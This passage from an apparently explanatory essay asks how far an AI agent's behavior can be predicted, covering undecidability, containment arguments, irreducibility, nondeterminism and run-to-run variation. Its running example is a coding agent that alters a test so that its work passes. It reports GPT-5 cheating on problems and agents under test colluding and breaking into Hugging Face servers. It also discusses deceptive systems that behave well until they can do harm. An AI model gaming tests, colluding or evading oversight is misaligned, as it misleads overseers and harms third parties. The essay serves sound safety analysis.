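These are all proofs that suitable weights exist. Training may never find such weights, and a trained network may use its generated text differently from the networks in the proofs. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large transformer a polynomial number of times probably takes too much computation to be practical.

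### External memory

An agent can also keep notes in files, which may hold far more than the network can read at once. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) explained that a language model that chooses its tokens without randomness and can read only a limited number of them is equivalent to a finite automaton, because it has only finitely many possible inputs. He showed that unlimited external memory removes this limit in principle. He connected such a model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an unlimited memory and got it to simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, without changing the model's weights.

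The memory holds a prompt for each of the 15 states, the symbol in each cell of the tape, and the position of the head. In each cycle, ordinary code fetches the prompt for the current state and inserts the symbol under the head. The model responds with the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. A simple text-matching routine stores these in the memory, and the cycle repeats until the machine halts. In state A, for example, the head always moves right, and the machine switches to state B if the symbol was a 0 or stays in state A if it was a 1. With 15 states and two symbols, the model has to respond correctly to at most 30 different prompts.

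*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) considers this result weaker because it relies on text-matching code outside the model, and claims that a model can be universal without such additions. A more basic reservation is that a table with 30 entries could replace the network. The unlimited memory makes even a controller that simple universal, so the result is little evidence of how a network with 540 billion weights otherwise behaves. A coding agent becomes universal even more easily, since it can write a program and run it.

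Real agents fall short of the idealizations in several ways:

| Idealization | Results that use it | Real agents |
|---|---|---|
| Precision grows with the text | TC⁰ for one pass, P for polynomially many tokens | Precision is fixed, for instance at 16 bits |
| The text can grow without limit | The same results | The model reads at most a fixed number of tokens |
| Attention averages exactly over the highest-scoring positions | P for polynomially many tokens | Attention gives every position some weight |
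| Someone designs the weights or prompts for the purpose | P for polynomially many tokens, universality with memory | Training sets the weights, and users write the prompts |
| External memory is unlimited | Universality with memory | Disks are finite |

The assumption of idealized attention may matter least. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof that transformers with ordinary attention can simulate any Turing machine if their precision can grow and they can generate unlimited text.

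### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

If an agent can imitate any Turing machine, questions about what it will ever do can be undecidable. A question about programs is decidable if one program can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that the halting problem, whether a given program will ever stop on a given input, is undecidable.

Suppose a program $H$ could always correctly determine whether a program $p$ halts on an input $x$. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses $H$ to check whether that program halts when given its own text. $D$ runs forever if $H$ outputs yes and halts if $H$ outputs no. When $D$ is given its own text, it does the opposite of what $H$ predicts, so $H$ cannot always be correct.

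In 1953 Henry Rice extended this result to every nontrivial property of what a program computes, meaning any such property that some programs have and others lack. For example, no program can determine, for every program, whether that program ever prints the letter X. Given any program $p$ and input $x$, we can write a new program that runs $p$ on $x$ without printing anything and then prints X. The new program prints X exactly when $p$ halts on $x$, so a reliable test for printing X would solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem does not cover a program's running time or properties of its text, such as its length.

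Both theorems concern infinitely many cases at once. A single yes-or-no question is always decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which, but it can still be extremely hard to answer. Suppose a user tells the coding agent to search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and to alter the test only if the search succeeds. To predict whether a perfectly obedient agent with unlimited time and memory would ever alter the test, a forecaster would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. If the agent has to stop after an hour, the prediction is easy, because earlier searches have found no such number below four billion billion, and an hour's search from the beginning would not get nearly that far.

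### Applying the theorems to AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, use the halting problem to argue that nobody can reliably contain a superintelligent AI. They imagine a function $\text{Harm}(R, D)$ that determines whether a program $R$ will harm humans when run on input $D$. They construct a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine $T$ on an input $I$ and, if $T$ halts, harms humans. This program is harmful exactly if $T$ halts on $I$, so a function that always detected harm would solve the halting problem. They also assume that a superintelligence could imitate any Turing machine and that its input could be as complex as the world, and conclude that containment is incomputable.

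Other writers draw similar or broader conclusions. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), collects results of this kind about determining the properties of arbitrary AI systems. *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from the halting problem that artificial agents cannot predict the outcome of their own algorithms before running them. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim to prove from undecidability and irreducibility that misalignment, the failure to pursue the goals people intended, is inevitable in sufficiently general AI systems.

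The conclusion of *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* is false as a general statement. For example, a program that moves a glider a million cells along its diagonal can easily calculate the glider's final position before moving it.

Undecidability also does not make misalignment inevitable. Even if no method can identify every aligned program, any that a method misses are still aligned. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary programs, but argue that developers can build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems by combining components already verified.

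The argument by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid for their definition of containment, which requires a controller to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A more cautious controller could block every program it cannot prove harmless. It would reject some harmless programs, including those that are harmless only because $T$ never halts, but neither Turing's theorem nor Rice's rules out such a controller. Software engineers already use this approach, called formal verification, for train scheduling and other safety-critical systems.

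Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as input. Their point about the input is serious, because nobody has a precise model of the world against which to prove an action harmless. Their point about the language is weaker, because programmers write many easily verified programs in such languages. The argument applies best to an inspector who must judge whatever programs other people submit, and least to a developer who can choose a design that is easy to check.

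Their own comparison with "busy beavers" shows how much people can learn about individual cases of an undecidable problem. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that takes the most steps before halting of any machine with the same number of states. In 2016 the best known five-state machine halted after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody had determined whether about 40 others ever halt. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, proved that no five-state machine runs longer and still halts, although no general method can find the maximum for every number of states.

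### Limits on time and memory

Whether an agent will alter the test within $T$ steps is decidable, because a forecaster can run an exact copy under the same conditions for $T$ steps. This remains true if the agent writes and runs its own programs, as long as their steps count toward $T$.

Existing systems have such limits. Melo and colleagues note that the software running a language model stops it after a fixed number of tokens, even if the model has not generated an end token. They warn that an agent puts this process inside another loop, which may have no limit. A scaffold can restore the guarantee of stopping by ending the agent's run after a fixed number of steps. The limit also has to cover anything the agent leaves running, such as a background process that keeps changing files after the agent has stopped.

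If a machine has limited memory, whether it halts is decidable in principle, even without a time limit. A closed deterministic machine with $n$ bits of memory, like a ring of $n$ black or white cells, must halt or begin to repeat itself within $2^n$ steps. A computer that checks it needs only about twice the memory, enough for a copy of the machine and an $n$-bit step counter. Melo and colleagues therefore overstate the memory required when they claim that checking one computer takes a much larger computer, which would need a still larger one to check it, and so on. The difficulty is time, because for a machine with a million bits of memory, the limit of $2^n$ steps is a number with about 300,000 digits.

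They suggest designing systems so that the number of cases to check is closer to $2^{80}$. At a billion cases per second, checking that many would still take a single processor about 38 million years, or a million processors about 38 years.

Melo and colleagues propose several ways to make sure that a system halts. A counter can force the network into a final state after a certain number of steps. Alternatively, the system's goal can include a cost for time that eventually exceeds any possible reward:

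$$U(t,s) = R(s) - C(t)$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$, and $C(t)$ is a penalty that keeps growing with time $t$. A counter in the scaffold's code is more dependable, because the penalty only works if the trained network pursues $U$.

They also describe a filter that checks each output with a function $J$ and replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. The filtered system is aligned by construction, but only as judged by $J$, and they acknowledge that defining $J$ is the main difficulty. In the coding example, $J$ could reject any command that writes to the test file. Nobody knows how to write a comparable function for harm in general. They concede that guaranteed halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't ensure that the system is aligned or that the check is practical to run.

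### An agent that acts against the prediction

Prediction can fail even for a finite run if the agent learns the prediction before it acts. Suppose a forecaster must write either "will alter the test" or "will not alter the test" in a file, and the agent is instructed to read the file and do the opposite. Either prediction will be wrong, even if the forecaster, like Laplace's demon, knows all the conditions and has unlimited time to calculate.

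The agent in this example follows a simple rule: it does the opposite of whatever prediction it is told. If $p = 1$ stands for a prediction that it will alter the test and $p = 0$ for a prediction that it will not, the agent's response is $a(p) = 1 - p$. A correct announcement would require $p = a(p)$, which neither value satisfies. Yet anyone who knows the rule and the announcement can predict exactly what the agent will do. The forecaster can also write down the correct prediction and keep it hidden from the agent. The paradox therefore shows that some predictions cannot be correct if they are announced to the agent, not that the agent is unpredictable.

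Announcing a probability sometimes avoids the problem. Suppose the agent alters the test with probability $r(p)$ after reading a forecast of $p$. The forecast is correct if $p = r(p)$. If $r$ is continuous, meaning that small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in behavior, then at least one such $p$ exists by the intermediate value theorem. For example, if $r(p) = 1 - p$, the correct forecast is one half. But an agent that alters the test exactly when the forecast is below 50% makes every announced probability wrong, because $r$ drops from 1 to 0 at 50%.

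An agent could also run the predictor's program itself. In Melo and colleagues' proof, an AI system contains a copy of the program that is supposed to verify it, runs that program on its own code, and then does the opposite of what the program concludes. Turing's program $D$ treats $H$ in the same way. However, the agent must have time to finish the predictor's calculation before it acts. If the agent has to stop after $T$ steps and the predictor takes more than $T$ steps, the agent cannot find out the prediction. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent from beginning to end and then reports the result is slow enough that the agent cannot contradict it this way.

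### Irreducibility as a condition of agency

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, a preprint by Azadi (2025), goes further than the arguments about AI safety by claiming to prove that the behavior of any autonomous agent is undecidable in some respect, and that this undecidability leads to computational irreducibility. It defines an agent as autonomous if it has internal states that don't depend only on its immediate inputs, generates some of its actions from its own internal logic, and can read from and write to its environment. If Azadi is right, nobody could fully predict such an agent's behavior from outside.

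The definition is too weak to support this conclusion. A garden light with a timer and a light sensor meets all three conditions. But it has only a few internal states, so in a finite environment every question about what it will do is decidable. The proof that autonomous agents are universal matches each state of a universal Turing machine with a state of the agent and uses the environment as the tape. This requires an agent with enough states and an environment with unlimited space, and the definition guarantees neither. Azadi's first theorem also assumes that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, which comes close to assuming that it is universal.

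The preprint's definition of irreducibility also fails. It requires that for almost every input $i$ of a process $P$,

$$K(P(i) \mid i) \ge \text{Time}_P(i) - c$$

where $K(P(i) \mid i)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input, and $c$ is a constant. But the process itself is such a program, so the left side can never exceed the length of $P$ plus a constant. A process that runs long enough on most inputs therefore cannot be irreducible by this definition, however hard it is to speed up. Rule 110, which Azadi treats as an established example of irreducibility although that remains unproved, has a very short program and can run for any number of steps.

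The argument from undecidability to irreducibility also has a gap. Azadi argues that a fast way to calculate future states would let someone search them for a given property, which would contradict undecidability. There is no contradiction, because anyone can already do the same search slowly by running the system. Either search will eventually find the property if it occurs, but neither can confirm that it never will.

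Azadi writes that AI systems "cannot possess genuine agency or autonomy", but cites another author for this claim instead of deriving it from the theorems. A coding agent that keeps notes and edits files seems to meet the preprint's own conditions for autonomy. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unlimited computing resources. The preprint is not peer-reviewed, and its reference list has the same book chapter under two different sets of authors, so readers should check its citations.

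### Shortcuts in real models

Speculative decoding generates a large model's text in fewer successive steps. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. This works because a transformer can compute its probabilities for many positions at once if the text at those positions is already there.

Let $p(x)$ be the large model's probability for a token $x$, and $q(x)$ the small model's. The software accepts a drafted token with probability

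$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0,\, p(x) - q(x))$, discards the rest of the draft and starts a new one. This rule gives every token exactly the probability the large model assigns to it.

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The large model gives A a probability of 70% and B 30%, while the small model gives each 50%. The software always accepts a drafted A, and accepts a drafted B with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60%. It therefore accepts 80% of drafts (50% that are A and 30% that are B). It replaces the other 20%, all rejected Bs, with A, which brings A's share to the required 70%. In general, the acceptance rate is $\sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$. It varies with the two models and the kind of text, and is usually higher for predictable passages such as standard code.

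If each drafted token has an independent 80% chance of acceptance and the small model drafts four at a time, one pass of the large model yields on average

$$1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + 0.8^3 + 0.8^4 \approx 3.4$$

tokens. The software can then generate 100 tokens in about 30 rounds instead of 100. Text generation is therefore not strictly irreducible if irreducibility means that the large model has to produce one token per round. But the gain in this example can never exceed a factor of five, and formal definitions of irreducibility ignore constant factors. The large model also still processes every token in the final text, along with drafted tokens that the software rejects, so the total amount of arithmetic goes up. Speculative decoding saves time by doing more of the work in parallel.

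A forecaster who wanted to avoid running the large model would have to rely on the small one alone, without corrections. At 80% agreement per token, the small model would match an average of four tokens before its first mistake. The chance that it would match 100 tokens in a row is

$$0.8^{100} \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 2 in 10 billion. To have an even chance of matching 100 tokens, it would need to agree with the large model 99.3% of the time, and for 10,000 tokens it would need 99.993%.

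These figures assume that each token has the same chance of matching and that matches are independent. Real mismatches may cluster. If the small model matched every token in 80% of 100-token passages and none in the rest, it would have an 80% chance of matching a whole passage. If it instead always matched 75 of the 100 tokens and had an independent 20% chance on each of the other 25, the average agreement would still be 80%, but the chance of a perfect match would fall to about 3 in a billion billion. An agent's run may combine text that is easy to match, such as long stretches of standard code, with a few harder tokens that determine its next action.

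An 80% acceptance rate can also overstate how many of the large model's tokens the small model can guess in advance. In the example with tokens A and B, the two models agree 80% of the time if they use the same random number and each chooses A whenever that number is below its own probability for A. If the forecaster doesn't know the number and draws another, they agree only 50% of the time. Even an exact copy of the large model would match it only 58% of the time. The remaining 42% is due to the unknown random draws, and no amount of computation would recover it. At temperature 0 this problem disappears, apart from hardware effects, because the software accepts a drafted token only if it is the large model's top choice.

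For a coarse prediction, the small model does not need to match the trajectory. It might alter tests about as often as the large model even though the two write different text. However, a high rate of agreement on single tokens does not guarantee this. If two models' next-token probabilities always overlap by at least $1 - \varepsilon$, the frequencies with which they alter tests over $n$ tokens can still differ by as much as

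$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $n = 100$, this bound is almost 1, which is too large to be informative. To guarantee a difference of at most five percentage points over 10,000 tokens, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.000005. The real difference may be much smaller than the bound, but a forecaster would have to measure it by comparing runs of both agents under the same conditions.

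## How much of an agent's behavior depends on conditions outside the network?

A network's weights determine how it responds to any given text, but much of the text an agent reads during a run comes from its environment. In *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022), Peter S. Park argued that an advanced AI agent and its environment together are probably computationally irreducible. If so, the most efficient way to predict the agent's behavior is to run it in that exact environment, and studying its internal data provides no shortcut. The argument is partly about how much computation a prediction takes and partly about facts about the environment that the predictor doesn't have. Those facts would be missing even if the network were very simple.

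### The analogy with ecosystems

Park argues for irreducibility by analogy with living systems and does not offer a proof. His main source is an ecology paper, *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, in which Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011) argue that many ecosystems are irreducible. An astronomer can calculate the earth's position millions of years ahead without tracing every movement in between, but they believe no such shortcut exists for a forest.

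They give three causes. One is that nobody can list in advance which features of an environment will matter to a species. If the climate moves outside the range scientists have observed, they cannot use past data to decide which features to put in a model. Another is the complexity of ecological communities. Ten species form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a change in one species can spread to many others. Finally, living things create new opportunities for one another. The first trees, for example, made room for climbing animals and plants that grow on branches. Park thinks all three causes probably apply to AI agents as well.

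Beckage and colleagues distinguish irreducibility from chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in describing the starting state grow exponentially, so forecasts fail for lack of precise data. In an irreducible system, a forecaster has no shortcut even with perfect data. Yet much of their case for irreducibility concerns missing data. They write that for new combinations of species "no observations or experience exists to parameterize a model". Anyone can simulate Rule 110, but an ecologist without those observations cannot even run a simulation.

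They also hold that people can learn the future of an irreducible system only by letting it develop at its own pace. This is true of a forest, because nobody has a copy of it, but a faster computer can run the same program sooner. Their own example is a three-color cellular automaton that seems to settle shortly before step 9,000, and anyone who repeats the run will get the same result. AI agents fall in between, because developers can copy an agent's weights, code and files, but not the live websites and people it deals with.

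Beckage, Kauffman and colleagues (2012), in *More complex complexity*, add that forecasters can still predict a computationally irreducible system, but only in less detail. They expect more detail to be lost for living systems than for physical ones, because the rules and possible states of living systems change. AI agents also change their surroundings, by writing programs and leaving files that other agents may find. But these actions change the computer's state and not its rules, because the same processor runs any new program. An exact copy of the whole machine would therefore reproduce the changes.

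### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Park accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but he expects the predictions to be narrow, typically only that some quantity will rise or fall. He therefore favors simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions available to an agent. Write-protecting the test file would be one such measure, because it works regardless of what the network computes.

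In a comment on Park's *The limited upside of interpretability*, the AI safety researcher Erik Jenner agreed that nobody will be able to predict an advanced AI's behavior in detail without running it. But he argued that some internal facts might be easy to find and enough to answer an important coarse question. Someone who knows roughly how AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, if researchers found that an unfamiliar network searches through possible moves and assigns high values to clearly winning positions, they could guess, before it had played a game, that it would play well. Jenner also imagined researchers finding a computation that checks whether an AI is still in training and strongly affects its other behavior. He called this scenario unrealistically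 optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that ruled it out.

Park replied that a researcher would have to be "extremely lucky" to extract such facts quickly. He expected experiments in secure facilities, like the laboratories that handle the most dangerous viruses, to yield more information for the effort. Jenner answered that such experiments cannot replace interpretability for detecting deception, because a deceptive system might behave well until it had a real chance to do harm. By then they disagreed about how often researchers can find useful internal facts with little effort, which irreducibility does not settle.

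The chess example works partly because AlphaZero will win against almost anything an amateur is likely to try, so predicting the win doesn't require knowing the amateur's moves. It still requires one fact from outside the network, that the opponent is not a stronger program. Whether a coding agent alters a test often depends much more on its surroundings. A fact about the network's internals is enough to predict a behavior only if that behavior stays the same across nearly all the conditions the agent may meet.

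Another commenter, Beth, objected that the argument would prove too much, since knowing a person's goals and habits allows many useful predictions. Park agreed and said his main point was that intentions are difficult to identify from internal data. This is weaker than his original claim that internal data offer no shortcut.

### Network factors and environment factors

The formula for the probability of a trajectory has one factor from the network and one from the environment for each step. Someone with complete knowledge of the network can calculate every network factor, but cannot derive the environment factors, the prompt or the environment's starting state from that knowledge.

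This gap does not depend on irreducibility. It would remain even if a simple rule replaced the network: try to repair the function, and if three repairs fail and the test file is writable, change the expected value. A forecaster could work out what this rule prescribes in a given situation without a simulation. But to predict whether the agent will alter the test in a particular run, the forecaster would also need to know whether the repairs will fail and whether the file is writable, which the rule does not specify.

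One can calculate how much such missing facts matter. Let $c$ stand for one set of conditions, such as a particular prompt, let $w_c$ be the share of runs that take place under those conditions, and let $q_c$ be the frequency of altered tests in those runs. The overall frequency is $q = \sum_c w_c q_c$, and the uncertainty about a single run divides as follows:

$$q(1-q) = \sum_c w_c\, q_c(1-q_c) \;+\; \sum_c w_c\,(q_c - q)^2$$

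The terms with $q_c(1-q_c)$ measure the uncertainty that remains when the forecaster knows the conditions of the run, and the squared differences measure the uncertainty that comes from not knowing them.

For example, Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 92% of one set of problems under a loose prompt and on 1% under a strict one. If half of users wrote each prompt, $q$ would be 46.5% and the equation would be $0.249 = 0.042 + 0.207$. Not knowing the prompt would then account for 83% of the uncertainty. Irreducibility might make the two rates hard to derive from the network's weights, although anyone can estimate them by sampling. Irreducibility does not affect the shares $w_c$, which depend on what users type.

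Park's preferred method also requires this information, because nobody can run an agent in its exact environment without knowing what that environment contains. He acknowledges that people who don't know it have to use a simplified model, but he presents this too as a limit on predicting irreducible agents, although it would also apply to the agent with the card.

### How small differences grow

Each result from the environment becomes part of the text that the network reads next, so one changed result can alter every later response. Suppose the coding agent runs its failing test on a shared machine. Usually the tool reports that the function returned 11 instead of 12, and the agent looks for an error in the function. Occasionally the machine is so busy that the tool reports only that the test timed out. The agent may then suspect the test itself and change it. If it alters the test in 2%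 of ordinary runs and in 30% of runs with a timeout, and one run in ten times out, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.048$$

More than 60% of the altered tests would then occur in the few runs with a timeout. A researcher might work out both rates from the network and still not know how often the machine is busy.

Random draws have a similar effect. Even if the most likely token has a probability of 99.9% at every step, the software will choose it every time in less than 1% of 5,000-token runs, because $0.999^{5000} \approx 0.007$. Many of the deviations are harmless, such as a different variable name, but some change which file the agent opens next. A forecaster who knew the seed could reproduce the draws, so this unpredictability also comes from missing information.

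Temperature, which controls how much random sampling affects the output, is another setting outside the network. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same scaffold. Another model, Devstral-2, solved about 64% at temperatures of both 0.2 and 0.

At temperature 0 the model doesn't choose tokens at random, yet identical requests can still produce different text. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab investigated why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers asked an open-weight model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd,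 where 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Rounding makes such differences possible. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, it calculates $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. At temperature 0, a tiny change in the scores can affect the choice of token only if the top two are nearly tied, so two texts may be identical for a long stretch before they diverge. After that, the network reads different text in each run, which leads to further differences even without rounding.

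The number of requests that a server processes together varies, and the software groups its additions differently for large and small batches. One user's text can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. The server is deterministic for someone who knows all the requests, but an individual user cannot see the others, so for that user the load on the server is an external condition in Bedau's sense. Another common explanation for varying output is parallel processing, on the assumption that a chip adds numbers in whatever order its cores finish. Bjarnason and colleagues list this among the causes, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that it plays no part in the usual forward pass, and shows that repeating the same multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

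Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the software down. With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the improved version of this software took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 62% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a program that serves language models. SGLang also lets users fix the seed of each request, which makes runs at higher temperatures repeatable too. Websites, clocks and busy machines can still return different results from one run to the next.

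### Variation between repeated runs

Several 2026 papers report how often repeated runs of the same agent end differently. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two sets of first attempts by the model M2.7 at 980 web-development tasks, all at temperature 0. In one set, a simulated user gave feedback, but only after a first attempt had failed, so the feedback could not affect the comparison. On 113 tasks (11.5%), one attempt passed and the other failed.

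This percentage also limits how well anyone can forecast single runs. If an agent passes a task with probability $p$, two independent runs disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A forecaster who knows $p$ exactly has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)$ on "pass" and the same on "fail". The form of the Brier score that Tabatabaei Ghomi uses adds the two, which gives $2p(1-p)$, the same as the disagreement rate. A forecaster who knew the true pass rate of every task would therefore score about 0.115 on average, or about 0.058 in the simpler form that counts only the error on "pass". To do better, they would need to know details that differ between runs, such as the load on the server. For the same reason, a single rehearsal in a copy of the environment does not reliably predict the real run, even at temperature 0.

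Two other papers ran each model-task pair three times. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 database tasks under identical settings. *ContractBench* (2026) removed some outside sources of variation by giving agents a simulated clock and fixing all random seeds. The result was the same in all three runs for 86.6% of its 733 model-task pairs, and eight tasks accounted for most of the remaining variation. If a run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of disagreement is $3p(1-p)$ among three runs and $2p(1-p)$ between two, so two thirds of the observed share of disagreement estimates how often two runs would differ.

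| Agents | Conditions | Pairs of runs that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* | Identical settings | About 5% |
| 25 models in *ContractBench* | Temperature 0, simulated clock, fixed seeds | About 9% |
| M2.7 in *WatchPoint* | Temperature 0 | 11.5% |
| GLM-5 in *WatchPoint* | Temperature 0 | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* | Identical settings | 14% to 15% |

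Not all the agents in the table can be compared directly, because the papers used different tasks. An agent that fails a task every time also counts as consistent. Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome every time on 93 tasks, and it failed 28 of them. Agents can also vary much more than the table shows. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved an estimated 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so its success depended on the run for more than a third of the problems.

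To isolate the network's contribution, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Each environment factor (the probability of a tool's output given its input) is then 0 or 1, and can be determined from the tools' code. Any difference between runs must start in text generation, through random sampling or numerical effects.

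How strongly an agent reacts to small differences also depends on the network. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models five times each on 50 software problems with the same scaffold. Claude was the most consistent, followed by GPT-5, Gemini and Llama, and the order was the same on a set of question-answering tasks. The paper suggests that a model's consistency is stable across benchmarks. Four models and two benchmarks are weak evidence for this, since two random orderings of four models would match one time in 24. The claim is still plausible, because random draws and rounding are less likely to change the text when a network strongly favors one token at most steps.

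### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' runs. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

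Several conditions outside the agents' weights shaped this behavior. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to break into a program using a specified weakness. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30% to 40% of the programs, which they did not intend. Agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. The agents also shared a store of software packages that did not separate one user's activity from another's, so they could find each other there. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with budgets large enough to run for days.

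The agents also acted on a false assumption. They had worked out answers that would have passed the test, but a paper about ExploitGym led them to expect that the test would also check how they had obtained those answers. METR concludes that they seem to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Even a complete understanding of the network would not have revealed which tasks were impossible or how OpenAI scored the test.

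The networks also influenced what happened. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the main message board during the attack joined in, and METR describes a general inclination to help other agents. Agents had already exchanged messages through the package store in June. On July 6, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store, which erased the messages. On July 8, agents set up two new message boards about five hours apart, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. Someone who knew about June could have predicted that agents would start communicating again, but probably not that this would lead to an attack on Hugging Face.

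Whether the messages count as outside information depends on where the forecaster draws the boundary of the system. The messages are unknown inputs to a forecaster who studies a single agent. If the forecaster instead treats the whole test as one system, the messages are outputs of the networks and follow in principle from the weights and the external conditions. The difficulty is then the amount of computation rather than missing information, because the forecaster would have to simulate tens of thousands of agents and deliver every message at the right moment.

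METR had no access to the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, so it could not rerun that model with solvable tasks, or with a separate package store for each agent, to find out which conditions affected the agents' behavior. Its investigators also relied on AI agents to read most of the records, and they expect that the report still contains some of those agents' errors.

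## When does understanding a network predict its behavior better than running it?

Running an exact copy of an agent under the same conditions predicts what the agent will do in any finite run. Park argued that no method based on the network's internals is more efficient, and he is probably right for a single ordinary run. Running the copy works less well when a behavior is so rare that it takes millions of runs to observe, or when the agent behaves differently in tests than in real use.

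### The cost of running an agent

An illustrative calculation shows how cheap a single run is. A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token it processes, a multiplication and an addition. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token, and a run comes to 100,000 tokens. Ignoring some extra work for attention, the run takes

$$2 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{5} = 2 \times 10^{16}$$

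operations. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second could do this in 20 seconds at full speed. Real runs take longer, because the model generates its tokens one after another and waits for its tools, but running the agent is still far less work than finding out how its network works.

Detecting rare behaviors takes much more computation. If an agent alters tests in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing no altered test in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5% when $pn$ is about 3. To rule out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence, developers therefore need about 3 million runs without an altered test, which take $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The same chip would need almost two years to do this, and a thousand such chips about 17 hours. If the behavior is harder to recognize than a changed file, a person or program would also have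 to read 300 billion tokens.

Rates this low matter for widely used models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. On average, it will produce one harmful response a day.

The 3 million runs also cover only the kinds of prompts and files the developers sampled, and the rate may be much higher for other kinds.

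### A network that adds

For a simple network, knowing the algorithm can replace running the network. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studied small transformers that had learned modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a limit, as on a clock. With a limit of 113, 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the network was given only worked examples, not the rule.

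The researchers found that the network converts numbers into rotations, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains with a diagram of points on a circle. For a number $a$, the network computes the sine and cosine of an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$. It then combines the rotations for $a$ and $b$ with a standard identity:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

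Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score that is roughly

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

where the sum covers a few values of $k$, called key frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, and at no other $c$ from 0 to 112. A single frequency would leave some wrong answers with almost the same score, but different frequencies favor different wrong answers, so adding them makes the correct one stand out.

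Anyone who knows this algorithm can predict the network's answer with one addition and at most one subtraction. But there are only $113^2 = 12{,}769$ pairs, so a computer can easily run the network on all of them, and somebody who tested a few hundred would probably guess the rule. Knowing the algorithm mainly gives people a reason to expect correct answers on untested pairs. That would be more useful for a network that adds modulo a six-digit number, which has at least 10 billion pairs.

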